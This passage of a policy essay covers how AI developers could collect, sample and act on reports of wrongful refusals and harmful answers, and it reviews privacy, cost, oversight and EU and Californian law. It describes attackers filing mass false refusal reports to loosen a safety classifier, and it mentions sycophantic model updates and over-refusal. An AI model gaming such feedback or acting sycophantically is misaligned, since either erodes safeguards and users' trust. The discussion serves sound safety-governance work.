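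The developer can take a much larger sample or look where harmful answers are likely to be. Suppose an automated check scores every answer for risk, and the 20,000 highest-scoring answers contain 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Judges who read 1,000 of those 20,000 would find about 45 harmful answers and could estimate that the 20,000 contain between 640 and 1,160.

That leaves 100 harmful answers among the 966,050 that looked safe. If judges read 5,000 of those, they would probably find no harmful answers, and could conclude only that the group contains fewer than about 580. A targeted sample therefore finds harmful answers with little reading, but a developer that reads only high-scoring answers will not learn what its scoring misses.

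This part of the review should also cover quietly weakened answers, because they don't appear among the refusals. The log should record any answer that a safeguard altered, even if the user never saw a notice.

### Acting on the results

Dai, Raji and colleagues compare two American systems that collect reports from the public. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond to it directly. The bureau handles complaints individually. Academics have found troubling patterns in the whole collection, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing it. By contrast, staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for patterns across many reports.

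A refusal channel should do both, and the developer should write down in advance what will trigger a review. For example, it could promise a review whenever judges find that more than 20% of sampled refusals are wrong, or when a language's share of complaints reaches twice its share of requests. On the harmful side, one confirmed bypass should be enough. Without such rules, a company that dislikes a result can find a reason to dismiss it. OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025 despite its own testers' doubts, and a rule that such doubts trigger a review might have forced a closer look.

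The rules should require an investigation rather than a looser filter, because the investigation may find that publicity caused the complaints or that the filter was right.

People who report a refusal should also hear what happened to their report. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user describes appealing a cyber abuse warning. OpenAI upheld the decision, and Support referred every later message back to the first appeal. OpenAI agreed in a reply that clearer information about what triggers a warning would be useful, but gave no date for providing it. That case concerned a warning, not a refusal, but the frustration would be much the same.

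The developer could answer most reports briefly, saying that the refusal was a mistake, that it followed the policy, or that reviewers couldn't reproduce it. Users who learn that the policy excludes their question can apply for special access instead of filing the same complaint repeatedly. The developer should also publish overall results on a fixed schedule, because announcing each finding as it came in could prompt more reports and distort the next month's count.

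### Privacy and cost

Some users currently have to give up privacy to report a refusal. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?* says that the company doesn't train its models on business customers' conversations by default, but may do so if they send feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes a similar exception for individuals who have opted out of training. A law firm that wants to report a bad refusal may therefore have to let the developer train on a conversation about a client's case.

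Google tells AI Studio users not to submit feedback on conversations that contain sensitive or personal information. This protects them, but it also excludes many refused questions about illness, addiction or abuse. To fix this, developers could ask users for separate permission to investigate the refusal and to train on the conversation. They could also let users remove names and identifying details before submitting, provided the edited request still triggers the refusal.

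Random sampling raises a harder problem because it exposes the conversations of people who never complained. Anthropic already reserves the right to analyse conversations that it flags for safety review, whether or not the user allowed their data to be used for training. Unflagged requests that the model answered are more sensitive and far more numerous. The developer could remove names automatically, restrict access to a small team and publish only totals. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no copy of their requests, so published results should state that they exclude those customers.

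The workload looks manageable. The samples above total 7,000 items (1,000 refusals, 1,000 high-risk answers and 5,000 others). If two judges each spend three minutes on every item, judging will take 700 hours, or about a month of full-time work for four people. Hard biology questions would take longer and need expensive specialists.

A government system could cost much more. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a mandatory American programme for reporting cyberattacks would cost billions of dollars over ten years. They still think reporting is cheaper than many other kinds of AI regulation, because companies do the paperwork only when something goes wrong, and a regulator can require less paperwork for minor cases.

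### Attackers who complain

An attacker could file complaints to weaken a filter. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) says an OpenAI engineer confirmed that false-positive reports from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, feed directly into the classifier's training. If nobody checked those reports first, someone could send hundreds of requests that only just break the rules, report every refusal as a mistake, and wait for the filter to loosen.

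To defend against attackers, a developer should train only on cases that judges have upheld and rerun its tests for harmful requests after every change. Anthropic says it reran such tests before releasing its August biology update. An attacker can still occasionally fool a judge, so no single account or coordinated group of accounts should supply more than a small part of the training data.

Attackers might also use the replies to learn the filter's limits. They can already learn most of this by sending requests and seeing which ones the system refuses. Anthropic charges for some refusals partly to make such testing expensive. In categories where the company believes its filters rarely err, including biology, customers pay for a refused request even if the model produced no output.

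A verdict upholding a complaint would give the user one more useful fact, that the developer considers the refusal mistaken and may soon stop making it. To limit the damage from disclosing this, the developer could restrict the number of reports per account, send verdicts in batches, and name the relevant rule without revealing which words triggered the block. A user who was charged for a mistaken refusal should get a refund, though refunds would give people another reason to complain.

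### Who should run the channel?

A developer that judges its own refusals has an interest in finding few errors, but only the developer has the logs, the old versions of the filter and the power to fix the fault. An outside body may also not last. Dai, Raji and colleagues mention UberCheats, a defunct browser extension for collecting data on Uber, and warn that many outside audits depend on grants from foundations.

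As a compromise, the developer could run the channel while outsiders check a random sample of its work. Suppose the developer's judges find 36 errors in a sample of 200 refusals and an independent panel finds 60 in the same sample. The developer would have to publish both figures and explain the difference. The panel may read the policy differently, so the developer should also publish the disputed cases, with personal details removed and dangerous cases withheld.

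Outsiders can also collect their own data from volunteers. Mozilla did this in 2020 and 2021 with RegretsReporter, a browser extension that gathered reports about YouTube's recommendations. The study found that the recommendation system was disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything because of the findings. A similar extension for chatbots could count all of a volunteer's requests as well as the refusals. Outsiders could then calculate how often requests are refused, although only for the kind of person who installs such an extension.

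### Three published proposals

Researchers have proposed several reporting systems for AI, and they suit different refusal errors:

| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | What follows | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated individual reporting | Anyone affected by a particular system | Any experience that seems wrong | An agreed response once reports form a pattern | Over-refusal |
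| Adverse event reporting | Developers, by law, and users if they wish | A short list of defined harms | Government agencies investigate and share findings | Severe under-refusal |
| Flaw disclosure | Mainly researchers and other expert testers | A particular flaw | The developer repairs it and others learn of it | Bypasses |

The closest proposal to the design above is aggregated individual reporting, which Dai, Raji and colleagues put forward in June 2025. They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They accept that reports may be too biased or too easily manipulated to be useful, and argue that the only way to find out is to build such a system. Their proposal doesn't include random samples of refusals, so on its own it could identify groups with unusual numbers of complaints but couldn't estimate the error rate.

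The California report recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because other industries have been overwhelmed by irrelevant reports. It also recommends making reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and sending reports to agencies that already have authority over the subject. Requiring reports wouldn't guarantee complete data, since Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. The list of harms would include a chatbot helping someone poison a relative, but almost certainly not a wrongly refused homework question.

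The third approach, which Longpre and colleagues set out in 2025, includes a standard worksheet for describing a flaw in an AI system. Dai, Raji and colleagues think a system that aggregates reports should adopt much of this approach, but point out that disclosing flaws doesn't by itself involve looking for patterns across many reports. Little of the approach deals with reports from ordinary users.

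Expert testers need legal protection as well as a reporting form. Bommasani and colleagues explain that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a tester who reports a bypass risks losing their account or facing legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbor" to protect such work. A bypass found on one company's model may also work on others, so every affected developer needs to receive the report before it becomes public.

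### Which laws cover refusal errors?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53, the two laws most relevant to incident reporting, imposes a general duty to count or correct wrongful refusals. Both deal mainly with serious harm, so they are more likely to cover under-refusals.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. High-risk systems include some that help decide who gets a job or a loan, but usually not general chatbots.

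The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the rules that define a high-risk system are delayed.

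Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe the Act has been broken complain to a national authority. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report such breaches, which mainly helps employees and contractors. Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the Omnibus left that date in place. Neither gives users a right to appeal against a refusal, because a chatbot doesn't break the Act by refusing to explain proteins.

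A harmful answer might be grounds for a complaint under Article 85 of the EU AI Act. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Someone who finds an image generator that still makes such images could now try a complaint.

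The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a fatal under-refusal could qualify. Under the third draft of the accompanying code of practice, developers would describe the "chain of events" and analyse its root cause, but Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to do that analysis.

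California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can also report one. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model's answer helped someone carry out an attack on that scale, the developer would have to report it. A scam message that cost one grandparent their savings would not qualify, nor would refusals to answer biology questions, however many there were.
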